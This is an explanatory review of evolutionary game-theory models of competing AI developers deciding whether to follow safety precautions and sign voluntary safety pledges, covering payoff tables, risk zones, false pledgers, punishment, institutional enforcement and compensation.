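# Voluntary safety pledges among competing AI developers: evolutionary models and real agreements

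## The race between developers and how it is modelled

A voluntary safety pledge is a promise by an AI developer to take precautions that no law requires. Such pledges attract interest because competition can discourage these precautions. Testing a system, fixing the problems found and waiting for approval all take time, so a developer that skips these steps gets ahead of one that doesn't. When most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, every developer has a reason to skip them, and all can end up taking risks they would have avoided if they could have decided together.

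The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* describes what is usually called "the AI race" as hundreds of races, some between companies and some between countries, with goals ranging from digital marketing to military hardware. Nobody has good data on how the competitors trade safety against speed, so a group of researchers around The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, turned to evolutionary game theory. This branch of mathematics studies which behaviours spread when individuals copy whoever is doing well.

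Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) set out the basic race game in *To regulate or not*. In the abstract of the 2020 version, they add that a race need not be real to do harm, because developers who believe in one will start to behave as if they were in it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added pledges to the same game in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Their conclusions about them depend heavily on how the game works without pledges.

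### The race game

Two developers compete to be first to build an AI product that will dominate its market. The race takes about W rounds of development. In the later papers W is an average, because the race continues after each round with a fixed probability. A probability of 99% gives an average of 100 rounds. In every round each developer chooses between two actions. SAFE means following the safety precautions, which costs c and gives a speed of 1. UNSAFE means ignoring them, which costs nothing and gives a speed of s, which is greater than 1.

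In each round, the developers divide a small benefit b, the revenue from their intermediate products, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a large prize B, which developers split if they finish together. A developer that takes risks may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p_r for a developer that always plays UNSAFE, and it falls in proportion for one that plays UNSAFE only some of the time. The probability that a developer that always plays UNSAFE keeps its winnings is p = 1 − p_r.

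Han and his co-authors mostly illustrate the game with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000, in arbitrary units. They also reduce the developers to two types, one that always plays SAFE and one that always plays UNSAFE. Each type's earnings then depend only on whom it meets:

| Developer and rival | Payoff in one round | Average per round over the race, prize included |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE against SAFE | −c + b/2 = 1 | B/2W + 1 = 51 |
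| SAFE against UNSAFE | −c + b/(s + 1) = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE against SAFE | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | p(sB/W + 2.4) = 152.4p |
| UNSAFE against UNSAFE | b/2 = 2 | p(sB/2W + 2) = 77p |

A developer moving at speed 1.5 finishes 100 steps in about 67 rounds, so a prize of 10,000 averages 150 a round. Adding the 2.4 a round from the market gives 152.4, and multiplying by p accounts for the chance of disaster. The SAFE rival never wins the prize and earns 0.6 a round.

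The prize is far larger than anything else in the table. Safety costs 1 a round, but the slower developer would lose the race even if SAFE cost nothing, so the main disadvantage of SAFE is the delay. The risk of being caught also has little effect. In the original version, an UNSAFE developer ran some risk of detection in each round and lost that round's market income if caught, but a loss of 2.4 out of 152.4 is too small to be a deterrent. The later papers leave detection out of the basic payoffs.

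Han and colleagues found that the overall outcome of a short race did not change when they added developers that begin with SAFE and then copy their rival's previous move. This kind of reciprocity is among the best-known routes to cooperation in the general theory of repeated games, but it fails in a short race. Against a constant risk-taker, the copier raises its income from 0.6 to about 2 a round, but the rival gains a one-round head start and wins the prize.

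### How the evolutionary method works

The payoffs describe one race between two developers. To see which conduct becomes normal, the researchers model a population of Z developers, usually 100, in which any developer can race any other and developers change their conduct by imitating one another.

In evolutionary models, a developer's success is its average payoff, which depends on the mix of strategies in the population. Suppose the disaster risk is 0.6, so that p = 0.4, and one developer in a hundred plays UNSAFE while the rest play SAFE. The UNSAFE developer meets only SAFE rivals and earns 152.4 × 0.4, or about 61. The others mostly meet each other and earn about 50.5.

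Next, developers compare payoffs and sometimes switch strategies. When A compares itself with B, A adopts B's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where f_A and f_B are their payoffs. This formula is the Fermi rule, and β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly developers respond to a difference in payoffs. At β = 0, the probability of switching is 0.5 whatever the payoffs. With the payoff gap of about 10.5 in the example, the probability that a SAFE developer copies the UNSAFE one is 0.53 when β is 0.01, 0.74 when β is 0.1, and practically 1 when β is 1. The published papers use all three of these β values.

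Imitation stops once all developers behave alike, so the researchers also let a developer occasionally switch strategy at random. They assume these switches are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next one appears. The population therefore never contains more than two strategies at once, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

The probability that a single newcomer takes over is its fixation probability. Let g(j) be the payoff lead of the newcomer's strategy when j developers use it. With Z developers the fixation probability is

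ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−βg(1)) + e^(−β(g(1) + g(2))) + … ),

where the sum runs on until Z − 1 developers have switched. If payoffs made no difference, ρ would be 1/Z, or 0.01 in a population of 100, and that serves as the yardstick. In the example, with β = 0.1, a lone UNSAFE developer takes over an all-SAFE population with probability of about 0.65. A lone SAFE developer in an all-UNSAFE population succeeds with a probability of roughly 10^(−88), which is to say never.

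The last step uses these fixation probabilities to calculate the share of time that the population spends in each uniform state. The population moves from one state to another each time a newcomer takes over, and this continues indefinitely. This kind of process is called a Markov chain. When the papers report that a strategy has a frequency of 80%, the figure is this long-run share of time, not a forecast that four companies in five will behave that way.

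### Risk-dominance and the three zones

It would be tedious to work out fixation probabilities for every combination of speed and risk, and for most purposes a simpler test is enough. Strategy A is risk-dominant against strategy B when a lone A-player is more likely to take over a population of B-players than a lone B-player is to take over a population of A-players. In a large population this is the case when

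(A's payoff against A) + (A's payoff against B) > (B's payoff against A) + (B's payoff against B).

Put differently, A does better than B in a population that contains equal numbers of both.

In the race, SAFE is risk-dominant when 51 + 0.6 > 152.4p + 77p, or when p_r is above about 0.775. Han and colleagues simplify the condition by keeping only the prize terms, which is reasonable when B/W is much larger than b. The condition becomes B/2W > p(sB/W + sB/2W). The right-hand side equals 3psB/2W, so B and W cancel, leaving p < 1/(3s), or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, this threshold is about 0.78.

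Each developer earns 51 if all play SAFE and 77p if all play UNSAFE. Dropping the small terms again, they are better off together playing SAFE when B/2W > psB/2W, which gives p_r > 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 at s = 1.5. The two boundaries divide all possible races into three zones.

In the high-risk zone (zone I), where p_r is above 0.78, SAFE prevails without outside help. At p_r = 0.9, an UNSAFE developer earns about 15 against a SAFE rival and 8 against another UNSAFE one, while SAFE developers earn 51 among themselves. SAFE must still gain its first adopters by chance, because a lone SAFE developer in an all-UNSAFE population earns 0.6 while the others earn nearly 8. SAFE earns more than UNSAFE only once about eighteen of the hundred developers have adopted it. After that it spreads easily, and UNSAFE developers can almost never take over an all-SAFE population.

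The dilemma zone (zone II) lies between p_r = 0.33 and 0.78. At p_r = 0.6, developers who all play SAFE earn 51 each, but a lone risk-taker among them earns 61, so they drift to UNSAFE and end up with about 31 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves both worse off. From about 0.67 upwards, nobody gains by being the first to switch to UNSAFE. At p_r = 0.75, for example, a lone risk-taker earns 38 against the SAFE developers' 51. But a SAFE developer who meets a risk-taker loses so much that UNSAFE is still risk-dominant (57 against 52 in the test above), and the population spends most of its time there. This upper part of the zone should be easier to fix, since developers there need only some assurance that the others will play SAFE.

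The low-risk zone (zone III) lies below 0.33, where risk-taking gives the developers a higher collective payoff and also wins out. At p_r = 0.2, universal UNSAFE conduct earns each developer about 62, compared with 51 for universal SAFE conduct. At s = 1.5, a risk-taker in this zone can still have nearly one chance in three of losing everything, and if shortcuts tripled a developer's speed, the boundaries would rise to 0.67 and 0.89. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and argue that enforcing safety there would lower welfare, by which they mean the developers' average payoff.

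These results are for two racers. With N racers, the lower boundary stays the same and the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At s = 1.5, the upper boundary is 0.94 for five developers and 0.98 for ten. As the field grows, the high-risk zone shrinks towards nothing and the dilemma zone replaces it, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one risk-taker, and one is enough to take the prize from everybody else. This is probably the least comforting result of the basic game, because even extreme danger to the risk-taker cannot be relied on to keep a crowded race safe.

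### What the game leaves out

The two developers in the model differ only in their choice of SAFE or UNSAFE. Real developers also differ in money, staff and computing power, and a rich one might be able to follow every precaution and still finish first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. They also note that real developers can choose how much precaution to take, rather than all or none, and can change speed during the race as they see how others are doing. The model also simplifies the population. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* describes the earlier results as belonging to "well-mixed" populations, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Far fewer than a hundred companies are at the front of AI development, and they do not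 pick their rivals at random.

The boundaries at 0.33 and 0.78 also depend on the race being short, so that the prize per round (100 in the example) is far larger than the market benefit of 4. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. Speed then stops mattering, while the cost of safety and the chance of detection become important. The dilemma can also reverse: over part of the range, SAFE conduct spreads although the developers would earn more by taking risks, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage speed in that case. The pledge model covers only short races. Whether AI development is a short race depends on how near the developers believe the prize to be, and they disagree about that.

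In the basic game, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. The 2019 paper also includes a variant in which the SAFE rival loses some or all of its earnings. This hardly moves the boundaries in a short race, because a SAFE developer racing against a risk-taker has only 0.6 a round to lose (see the table). Neither version includes harm to people outside the race, so a race in the low-risk zone, where developers do best by cutting corners, can still be bad for everyone else.

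No one has measured p_r or s for any actual AI system. The zones are a way of reasoning about races, and 0.33 and 0.78 are not estimates.

### What makes a pledge a commitment

That ignorance is a large part of the case for pledges. To penalise risk-taking only in the dilemma zone, a regulator would have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. Han and colleagues point to a problem David Collingridge described in a 1980 book, that nobody can predict a new technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control. They wanted an arrangement that works without this knowledge.

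Developers can penalise one another without a pledge. In their 2021 paper on incentives, Han and colleagues modelled two strategies in which a developer gives up some of its own speed to influence a rival. One plays SAFE and slows down any rival that has just played UNSAFE. The other plays SAFE and speeds up a rival that does the same. They suggest that real punishments might be reporting a rival to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate, and that rewards might be shared knowledge or staff. Because the rival does not have to agree to any of this, a developer in the low-risk zone can be slowed down for conduct that would have left both racers richer. This happens in the model when punishing slows the punisher only a little and the punished developer a lot.

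In the pledge paper, a commitment is an agreement between developers, made before the race starts, to play SAFE in every round. It stands only if all parties accept it. Any developer may refuse, and no one may then penalise it for playing UNSAFE. A developer that accepts also agrees that, if it breaks its word, either the partner who kept the agreement or an outside institution will penalise it. Plain punishment differs in that it does not require consent. Han and colleagues describe the game without pledges as one in which every racer has, in effect, agreed to play SAFE without having had a choice.

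A commitment in this sense differs from soft law because breaking it carries a penalty. Soft law is the lawyers' term for professional guidelines, codes of conduct and similar standards that organisations adopt voluntarily and governments cannot directly enforce. Joining a commitment is also voluntary, but after that it is closer to a contract. A company that publishes a safety policy on its own, however sincerely, has not made a commitment in this sense, because the policy does not depend on a partner also signing and nobody is entitled to penalise a breach.

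## What changes when developers can pledge before the race

In their pledge paper, Han and colleagues let each of the two developers decide whether to sign such a commitment before the first round of the race game. If one developer breaks the pledge, the partner that kept it slows the offender down in later rounds and loses some speed itself, as in their earlier work on punishment. Signing also lowers each signer's payoff by ε per round, because it means giving up other options.

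In a second version, an outside institution punishes developers. Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations for this role. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the version in which developers punish each other.

With a pledge stage, a developer can identify a risk-taking rival before the race starts, because the rival refuses to sign, and can choose its own conduct to match. In the basic game, a SAFE developer learns that its rival is a risk-taker only after the first round, when the rival is already ahead.

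### The five strategies

The model contains five strategies, and the labels in brackets are the paper's own.

| Strategy | Signs? | Conduct if both signed | Conduct without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledger (PS) | Yes | SAFE, and slows a partner that plays UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Non-punishing pledger (AS-in) | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| False pledger (AU-in) | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
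| Open risk-taker (AU-out) | No | does not arise | UNSAFE |
| Safe non-signer (AS-out) | No | does not arise | SAFE |

The conditional pledger and the non-punishing pledger both keep their pledges and differ only when they meet a developer that breaks its own. The conditional pledger punishes that developer at a loss to itself, while the non-punishing pledger leaves the punishing to others. Han and colleagues call the non-punishing pledger a second-order free-rider because it does its share of the safety work but not of the enforcement.

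The five strategies in Han and colleagues' model are a selection from a longer list. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, a 2025 model of players who have to coordinate their choice of technology, includes all eight combinations of three choices: whether to join the agreement, what to do if there isn't one, and whether to comply if there is. Han and colleagues leave several strategies out on the ground that they would lose anyway. One is a false pledger that punishes other false pledgers. It would do as well as an ordinary false pledger against everyone else, but in a population of its own kind the members would slow each other down, so the ordinary version would replace it. Han and colleagues also leave out of the main model a signer that plays SAFE when the other developer refuses, and this omission turns out to matter.

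The payoffs below follow from the basic game, with the same illustrative values. Each entry is what the row developer earns per round against the column developer, where p is the probability of escaping disaster. Signers earn ε less than the entry shown.

| | Conditional pledger | Non-punishing pledger | False pledger | Open risk-taker | Safe non-signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional pledger** | 51 | 51 | depends on the penalty | 77p | 152.4p |
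| **Non-punishing pledger** | 51 | 51 | 0.6 | 77p | 152.4p |
| **False pledger** | depends on the penalty | 152.4p | 77p | 77p | 152.4p |
| **Open risk-taker** | 77p | 77p | 77p | 77p | 152.4p |
| **Safe non-signer** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 51 |

In the basic game, UNSAFE is so tempting because a risk-taker earns 152.4p when its rival plays SAFE and falls behind. When developers can pledge first, an open risk-taker earns that much only against a safe non-signer. Against any signer it earns 77p, because signers also play UNSAFE when there is no agreement. Two false pledgers also earn 77p each, because both broke their pledges and so neither is entitled to punish the other.

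### Why open risk-taking stops paying

At a disaster risk of 0.6, p is 0.4. Two conditional pledgers earn 51 − ε each, and two open risk-takers earn about 31 each. When a conditional pledger meets an open risk-taker, both play UNSAFE and earn about 31. Ignoring ε, the first conditional pledger in a population of open risk-takers therefore loses nothing. Once there is a second, each earns about 20 more per round when they meet than against an open risk-taker.

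In the basic game, a lone SAFE developer had practically no chance of taking over a population of risk-takers. At the same risk and with β = 0.1, the formula for fixation probability gives a lone conditional pledger a chance of about 0.10, ten times what it would have if payoffs made no difference. An open risk-taker almost never takes over a population of conditional pledgers, because it earns 31 while they earn 51, so they have no reason to copy it.

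At a risk of 0.2, the comparison reverses, and two open risk-takers earn about 62 each while two conditional pledgers earn 51 each. A conditional pledger also earns 62 against an open risk-taker, but it earns less against another conditional pledger, so developers drop the pledge and take risks openly.

The test for risk-dominance shows where the switch occurs. Conditional pledgers have the advantage over open risk-takers when

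51 + 77p > 77p + 77p,

which reduces to 51 > 77p, or p_r above about 0.34. This is also the condition for two developers to earn more when both play SAFE than when both play UNSAFE. In the basic game the condition was 51 + 0.6 > 152.4p + 77p, which SAFE met only at risks above 0.775. The difference between these two figures is the dilemma zone, and conditional pledging removes it by taking the 152.4p out of the sum.

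The match holds for any prize and any length of short race, because keeping only the prize terms reduces the condition to p_r > 1 − 1/s, the lower boundary of the dilemma zone. Developers don't have to know the risk or the speed advantage for the switch to fall there. They only have to notice who is earning more, though in practice they would need to notice it before a disaster. A set-up cost of ε = 1 moves the switch slightly, to about 0.35, or to 0.36 if a signer has to pay even when the other developer refuses.

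Open risk-takers are held back because they cannot find a safe partner among the signers. Punishment plays no part, because the agreement gives nobody the right to punish them. The version with an outside institution supports this reading. It has no conditional pledgers in the paper's sense, since the institution does the punishing, but its non-punishing pledgers still play UNSAFE with anyone who refuses to sign, and Han and colleagues found outcomes similar to those with punishment between developers.

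If signers played SAFE with everyone, an open risk-taker among them would earn 61 to their 51 at a risk of 0.6, the same as in an all-SAFE population with no pledges. The risk-taker would never sign, so it would never face a penalty, and the dilemma would return in full.

In the model, a developer's threat to play UNSAFE is credible because carrying it out earns more than playing SAFE. Against an open risk-taker at p_r = 0.6, a developer earns 31 a round by playing UNSAFE and 0.6 by playing SAFE. At p_r = 0.9, UNSAFE still earns 7.7, compared with 0.6 for SAFE. This depends on the assumption that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. A company that cared about harm to other people might not want to respond to a reckless rival by taking the same risks, and if the rival knew this, the pledge would be much less effective.

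### Why copying a rival does not do the same job

Conditional conduct without a pledge is an older idea, but it did poorly in earlier results because a developer that starts SAFE and then copies its rival has already lost the lead to a risk-taker by the second round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a strategy that starts UNSAFE and then copies, and puts both copying strategies into an evolutionary model alongside developers that always play SAFE and others that always play UNSAFE. The payoffs of the copying strategies depend on the order of moves in a race of random length, so the paper estimates them from 10,000 simulated races per pairing.

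*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reconstructs a model of this kind from work by Domingos and Han. At a maximum risk of 0.10, the most common strategy is to always play UNSAFE. At 0.60 it is to start UNSAFE and then copy, and at 0.90 it is to start SAFE and then copy.

A developer that starts UNSAFE and then copies its rival avoids giving that rival the head start that ruins copiers who start SAFE. But two such developers will play UNSAFE until the race ends, because neither sees a SAFE move to copy. So the most common strategy in the middle of the dilemma zone produces the conduct everyone would prefer to avoid. A conditional pledger is just as hard to exploit, since it also opens with UNSAFE against a developer that hasn't signed. But two conditional pledgers recognise each other by their signatures and can play SAFE from the first round.

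### Which strategy prevails at each level of risk

Han and colleagues calculated how the time the population spends with each strategy changes as the disaster risk rises, using s = 1.5 and β = 1. They compared a penalty that reduces the cheat's speed by 1 and the punisher's by only 0.3 with one that reduces both speeds by 1.

The results follow the same pattern for both penalties. Open risk-takers prevail when the risk is low, where taking risks benefits developers most. Conditional pledgers prevail in the first part of the dilemma zone. In the rest of that zone and the high-risk zone, the paper reports that safe non-signers prevail. The cheaper penalty produces less UNSAFE conduct in the dilemma zone, and the expensive one lets some false pledgers survive.

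They then varied both sides of the penalty at several fixed levels of risk and compared the outcome with a blanket sanction, which penalises every UNSAFE developer whether or not it pledged. At p_r = 0.6, pledges lead to less UNSAFE conduct than the blanket sanction for most combinations of penalty. At 0.75 and 0.9, SAFE dominates under both arrangements, so the pledge's advantage is in the lower part of the dilemma zone. *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, a short 2022 conference summary by Han, Santos and colleagues, shows the same comparison across a range of development speeds. It reports that UNSAFE conduct in the dilemma zone is significantly reduced, but not eliminated.

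Han and colleagues repeated the calculation with the intensity of selection, β, set to 0.1 and 10 and found a similar pattern. At p_r = 0.6, for example, a lone conditional pledger takes over a population of open risk-takers with a probability of about 0.10 when β is 0.1, 0.26 when β is 1 and 0.47 when β is 10. All three are far above 0.01, and the probability of the reverse change is close to zero each time. A higher β makes developers quicker to follow the better payoff but doesn't change which payoff is better.

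### How false pledgers get in

Conditional pledgers have no defence against non-punishing pledgers. As long as everybody keeps the agreement, there is nobody to punish, so the two strategies earn the same. A non-punishing pledger that appears among conditional pledgers therefore spreads or dies out by chance, and its probability of taking over is 0.01 for any value of β.

False pledgers can enter once non-punishing pledgers have taken over. At p_r = 0.6, a false pledger signs, plays UNSAFE and earns 61 a round against non-punishing pledgers, who never retaliate and earn about 51 a round with each other. At β = 1, the false pledger is almost certain to take over. The whole population then plays UNSAFE instead of SAFE, even though every developer has signed a safety agreement.

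This can happen only when the risk is below about 0.67. Above that level, as in the basic game, no developer gains by being the first to play UNSAFE, even if no punishers remain.

The outcome depends on the penalty. Under the penalty that slows the punisher less, a conditional pledger that meets a false pledger cuts the false pledger's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and its own from 1 to 0.7. The false pledger is now slower and loses the race, so conditional pledgers can immediately take over the population again. In a recalculation from these rules, with p_r = 0.6, β = 1 and no set-up cost, conditional pledgers make up the population about 98% of the time in the long run, and the other two kinds of signer about 1% each.

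The penalty works much less well when it also cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0, because the false pledger, moving at 0.5, still wins in the end. A lone conditional pledger then can't break into a population of false pledgers. Open risk-takers have to replace the false pledgers first, and honest signers then replace the open risk-takers. If signing doesn't reduce a developer's payoff (ε = 0), false pledgers and open risk-takers earn the same, so open risk-takers replace false pledgers only by chance. In the same recalculation, false pledgers then hold the population about two-thirds of the time and conditional pledgers one-third. If signing reduces the payoff by just 0.1 a round, open risk-takers earn slightly more than false pledgers because they don't sign, and the share of conditional pledgers rises to a little under 80%. Han and colleagues give no value of ε for their figures, but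 their finding that conditional pledgers prevail under both penalties seems to require a value above zero.

Drift is probably less dangerous than the chain of takeovers suggests. The method allows only two strategies in the population at once, so non-punishing pledgers must replace every punisher before a false pledger can appear. In a mixed population, the remaining punishers would still provide some protection. At p_r = 0.6, with the penalty that burdens punishers less, a false pledger does better than honest signers only when more than about five in six honest signers have stopped punishing. With the more burdensome penalty, the figure is about three in four. A pledge system can therefore tolerate many members who never punish, but it becomes vulnerable when a large majority rely on others to do so.

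### Who prevails when the risk is high

The claim that safe non-signers prevail at high risk does not fit the payoffs in the paper. At p_r = 0.9, a conditional pledger earns 51 with its own kind and about 15 against a safe non-signer, because it plays UNSAFE against any developer that refused to pledge. The safe non-signer earns 51 with its own kind and 0.6 against the conditional pledger. The test for risk-dominance, which Han and colleagues use throughout, adds each strategy's two payoffs, giving about 66 for the conditional pledger and 52 for the safe non-signer. The set-up cost would have to exceed 7 a round, seven times the cost of safety, to reverse the result.

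Conditional pledgers and safe non-signers can't realistically invade each other, so risk-dominance alone doesn't determine which prevails. A lone conditional pledger among safe non-signers earns 15 while they earn about 51, and a lone safe non-signer among conditional pledgers earns 0.6 while they earn about 50. At β = 1, both takeovers have probabilities below 10^(−300). The outcome therefore depends on which of the two states the population is likely to reach from other states. At p_r = 0.9, a lone conditional pledger has about a one-in-three chance of taking over a population of open risk-takers, as does a lone non-punishing pledger. A lone safe non-signer has a chance of roughly 10^(−28), since it earns 0.6 while everyone else earns nearly 8. Recalculated on this basis, the long-run shares at high risk are about half conditional pledgers and half non-punishing pledgers, with almost no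 safe non-signers.

A variant in the paper's appendix may explain the discrepancy. A footnote describes signers in this variant as playing SAFE whether or not an agreement stands, but the appendix captions apply this to only one strategy, AU-in. That is the paper's label for the false pledger, which plays UNSAFE by definition, so it must be a mistake for AS-in, the non-punishing pledger. According to the explanation under the figures, conditional pledgers still play UNSAFE without an agreement, which is why the variant doesn't bring the dilemma back.

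Han and colleagues report that safety in the variant is about the same as in the main model. They say open risk-takers prevail at low risk, conditional pledgers at intermediate risk, and conditional and non-punishing pledgers together at high risk.

The main model's payoffs give that last result, whereas the variant's payoffs lead to safe non-signers. When a non-punishing pledger that always plays SAFE meets a safe non-signer, the two earn the same except that the signer pays ε. If ε is above zero, the population can drift from conditional pledgers to non-punishing ones and then move on to safe non-signers, which save the fee. After that, conditional pledgers effectively can't return. So each version of the model appears to produce the result that the paper reports for the other, and the simplest explanation is that the two sets of figures were swapped. This is an inference from the arithmetic,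 and the authors could check it against their code.

The paper's main conclusion still holds, because all three of these strategies play SAFE among themselves and the frequency of UNSAFE conduct at high risk stays close to zero in both calculations. The possible error affects whether developers keep signing agreements. In the published results, developers in a very dangerous race stop signing because they behave safely without being bound. In the recalculated results, they keep signing, and they play UNSAFE against a developer that plays SAFE but refuses to sign, as they would against any other non-signer.

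## Penalties and compensation for a broken pledge

The payoff table for the five strategies left open what a conditional pledger and a false pledger each earn when they race each other. Both have signed the pledge but the false pledger breaks it, so their payoffs depend on the consequences of cheating. In the models, the partner or an outside institution can slow the cheat down, or the cheat can owe its partner compensation.

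### When the partner punishes

The appendix to the 2021 paper on incentives, by Han and colleagues, contains the payoffs for a punisher racing a risk-taker, and the same payoffs apply when both have signed. The penalty starts in the second round, because the pledger has to see the cheat's first move before it can respond. In the first round the pledger moves 1 step and earns 0.6, while the cheat moves 1.5 steps and earns 2.4. After that the penalty cuts the cheat's speed from s to s − s_β, and carrying it out cuts the pledger's own speed from 1 to 1 − s_α. To finish, they still need

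(W − 1)/(1 − s_α) rounds for the pledger and (W − s)/(s − s_β) rounds for the cheat.

The developer that finishes the race in fewer rounds wins the whole prize. Each developer's payoff is its total earnings from the race divided by the number of rounds. If a cheat wins or draws, the model also multiplies the cheat's payoff by p, the probability of escaping disaster. A cheat that loses keeps the little it has earned.

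The table calculates this for a disaster risk of 0.6, a speed penalty of 1 and the two prices from Han and colleagues' pledge paper. The last two rows add each strategy's payoff against itself (51 for pledgers, 30.8 for cheats), as the risk-dominance test requires.

| | Price to the punisher s_α = 0.3 | Price to the punisher s_α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds after round one (pledger, cheat) | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
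| Rounds still needed (pledger, cheat) | 141 and 197 | never finishes, and 197 |
| Pledger's payoff against the cheat | 71.5 | −1.0 |
| Cheat's payoff against the pledger | 1.7 | 21.8 |
| Pledger's sum in the test | 122.5 | 50.0 |
| Cheat's sum in the test | 32.5 | 52.6 |

When the penalty sets the punisher back only slightly, the conditional pledger overtakes the cheat within three rounds and wins. It earns 71.5 a round, more than the 51 it would earn with an honest partner, because it no longer has to share the prize. Punishing is therefore no sacrifice overall. A pledger that doesn't punish the same cheat earns 0.6.

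Under the expensive penalty, the pledger stops making progress but keeps paying for safety. It loses 1 per round, so punishing is a sacrifice here. The cheat still wins, but it needs 198 rounds instead of 67, and its average payoff drops from 61 to 21.8. The two sums in the test are almost equal, but the cheat's is slightly larger. This fits the pledge paper's finding that some false pledgers survive when punishment is inefficient. Conditional pledgers pass the test only when the disaster risk is above about 0.62.

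The expensive penalty also works only because the model counts average earnings per round. Over the whole race, the punished cheat expects to earn about 4,300, slightly more than the 4,060 it would expect without the penalty, because its stalled rival leaves it the entire market. The penalty delays those earnings, which would matter to a company with impatient investors or other competitors close behind, but might not deter a company with neither.

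The result depends on who finishes first, so a small change in the punisher's own setback can change the payoff greatly. If the speed penalty stays at 1 and the punisher's setback is 0.49, the pledger wins and earns about 52 a round against a cheat. At 0.51, it loses and earns about 1.

Han and colleagues also derive a general condition for a penalty that costs both developers the same amount of speed. Punishers pass the test against risk-takers when

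p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r),

where r = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α) is the number of rounds the race then lasts. At s = 1.5 the required risk is 0.78 with no penalty, about 0.60 when both lose 1 (0.62 if the small terms are kept), and 0.50 when both lose 1.25. When both lose 1.5 or more, nobody ever finishes, and the required risk is 0.33, the bottom of the dilemma zone. A penalty that ruins the punisher as well can therefore protect an agreement, provided that it is harsh enough to keep the cheat from the prize.

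This differs from ordinary cooperation games, where Han and colleagues note that punishment helps only if it harms the offender much more than the punisher. But the threat is hard to believe, because once a partner has cheated, a pledger that punishes it earns less than one that does nothing.

### When an institution punishes

In the pledge model with an outside institution, a false pledger whose partner also signed loses s_β of its speed, and no developer in the race gives up anything to impose the penalty. Signers that play SAFE and leave enforcement to others are then enough to keep false pledgers out, so the slow drift away from punishing that previously let them in is no longer a danger.

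Han and colleagues ran this version with speed penalties of 1 and 0.5. In both cases pledges reduced UNSAFE conduct in the dilemma zone, though less so with the smaller penalty, and preserved the desired outcomes in the other two zones.

The payoffs in the race suggest why. Suppose the institution, like a partner, can act only from the second round. A penalty of 1 cuts the cheat's speed to 0.5 against an honest rival's 1, so the cheat loses and earns about 1.3 a round, while the honest signer earns about 102. A penalty of 0.5 only slows the cheat to the speed of a SAFE developer. The cheat keeps the half step it gained in the first round, finishes just ahead and takes the whole prize, worth about 102p a round. That is more than the 51 that honest signers earn among themselves whenever the risk is below about 0.5, so false pledgers can still invade in the lower part of the dilemma zone. If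 the 0.5 penalty applied from the first round, the two would tie and cheating would gain almost nothing. Han and colleagues don't specify which timing they assumed.

Unlike a partner, an institution can also punish two cheats that meet each other, because its rule depends only on whether both signed and whether a developer played UNSAFE. Read literally, the rule slows both cheats. With a penalty of 1 and a risk of 0.6, they earn about 11 a round instead of 31. A developer that takes risks without signing still earns 31, so one that intends to take risks does better not to sign.

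The model leaves out what the institution costs and why anyone would run it, and Han and colleagues leave cost to later work. Khan (2026), a philosopher, discusses both in *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins*, a study of how third parties came to enforce promises. She gives three advantages of third-party enforcement over enforcement by reputation. Contracts usually state more precisely what counts as keeping the promise. A court can make the offender deliver what it promised, or repay it, while a wronged partner can often only retaliate. Heavy penalties also take little effort or money from the victim. For example, a landlord whose tenant stops paying doesn't have to imprison or fine anybody, because a body that many people fund does the work.

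Khan also explains why outsiders might punish a broken pledge before any such body exists. She cites experiments by Jordan and colleagues in which players could punish somebody for treating a third person meanly. Other players then entrusted 16 percentage points more of their money to punishers than to non-punishers, and the punishers returned 8 points more of it. Punishing on somebody else's behalf can thus be worthwhile because it shows that the punisher is trustworthy. That motive seems weaker among rival AI companies, whose customers may not know or care which company reported another.

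### When the cheat compensates its partner

A slowdown makes the cheat worse off and helps its partner only indirectly, through the race. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models an agreement in which the cheat pays the partner directly. It uses a single round of the cooperation game rather than a race. A player who cooperates loses k and gives the other player v. Before the game, a player can propose that both cooperate, paying a set-up cost ε to arrange the agreement. If the other accepts and then defects, it owes the proposer compensation δ. If the other refuses, they don't play and both get nothing.

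With v = 2, k = 1 and δ = 4, two players who keep the agreement earn 1 each, before the set-up cost. A player that accepts and then defects receives 2 and pays 4, so it ends up with −2. The proposer loses 1 by cooperating and receives 4, so it ends up with 3, which is more than the 1 it would have earned if its partner had kept the agreement.

Players in this kind of model copy whoever earns more, so the gap between their payoffs matters. Each unit of compensation lowers the cheat's payoff by 1 and raises the honest player's by 1, which widens the gap by 2. A unit paid as a fine to an outsider widens it by only 1. Han and colleagues found that proposers prevail once the compensation δ exceeds a threshold a little above k, and that raising it further makes very little difference. When players instead punished defectors without any prior agreement, and gave up a similarly small amount of their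 own payoff to do so, the punishment had to be about 14 to produce the same level of cooperation.

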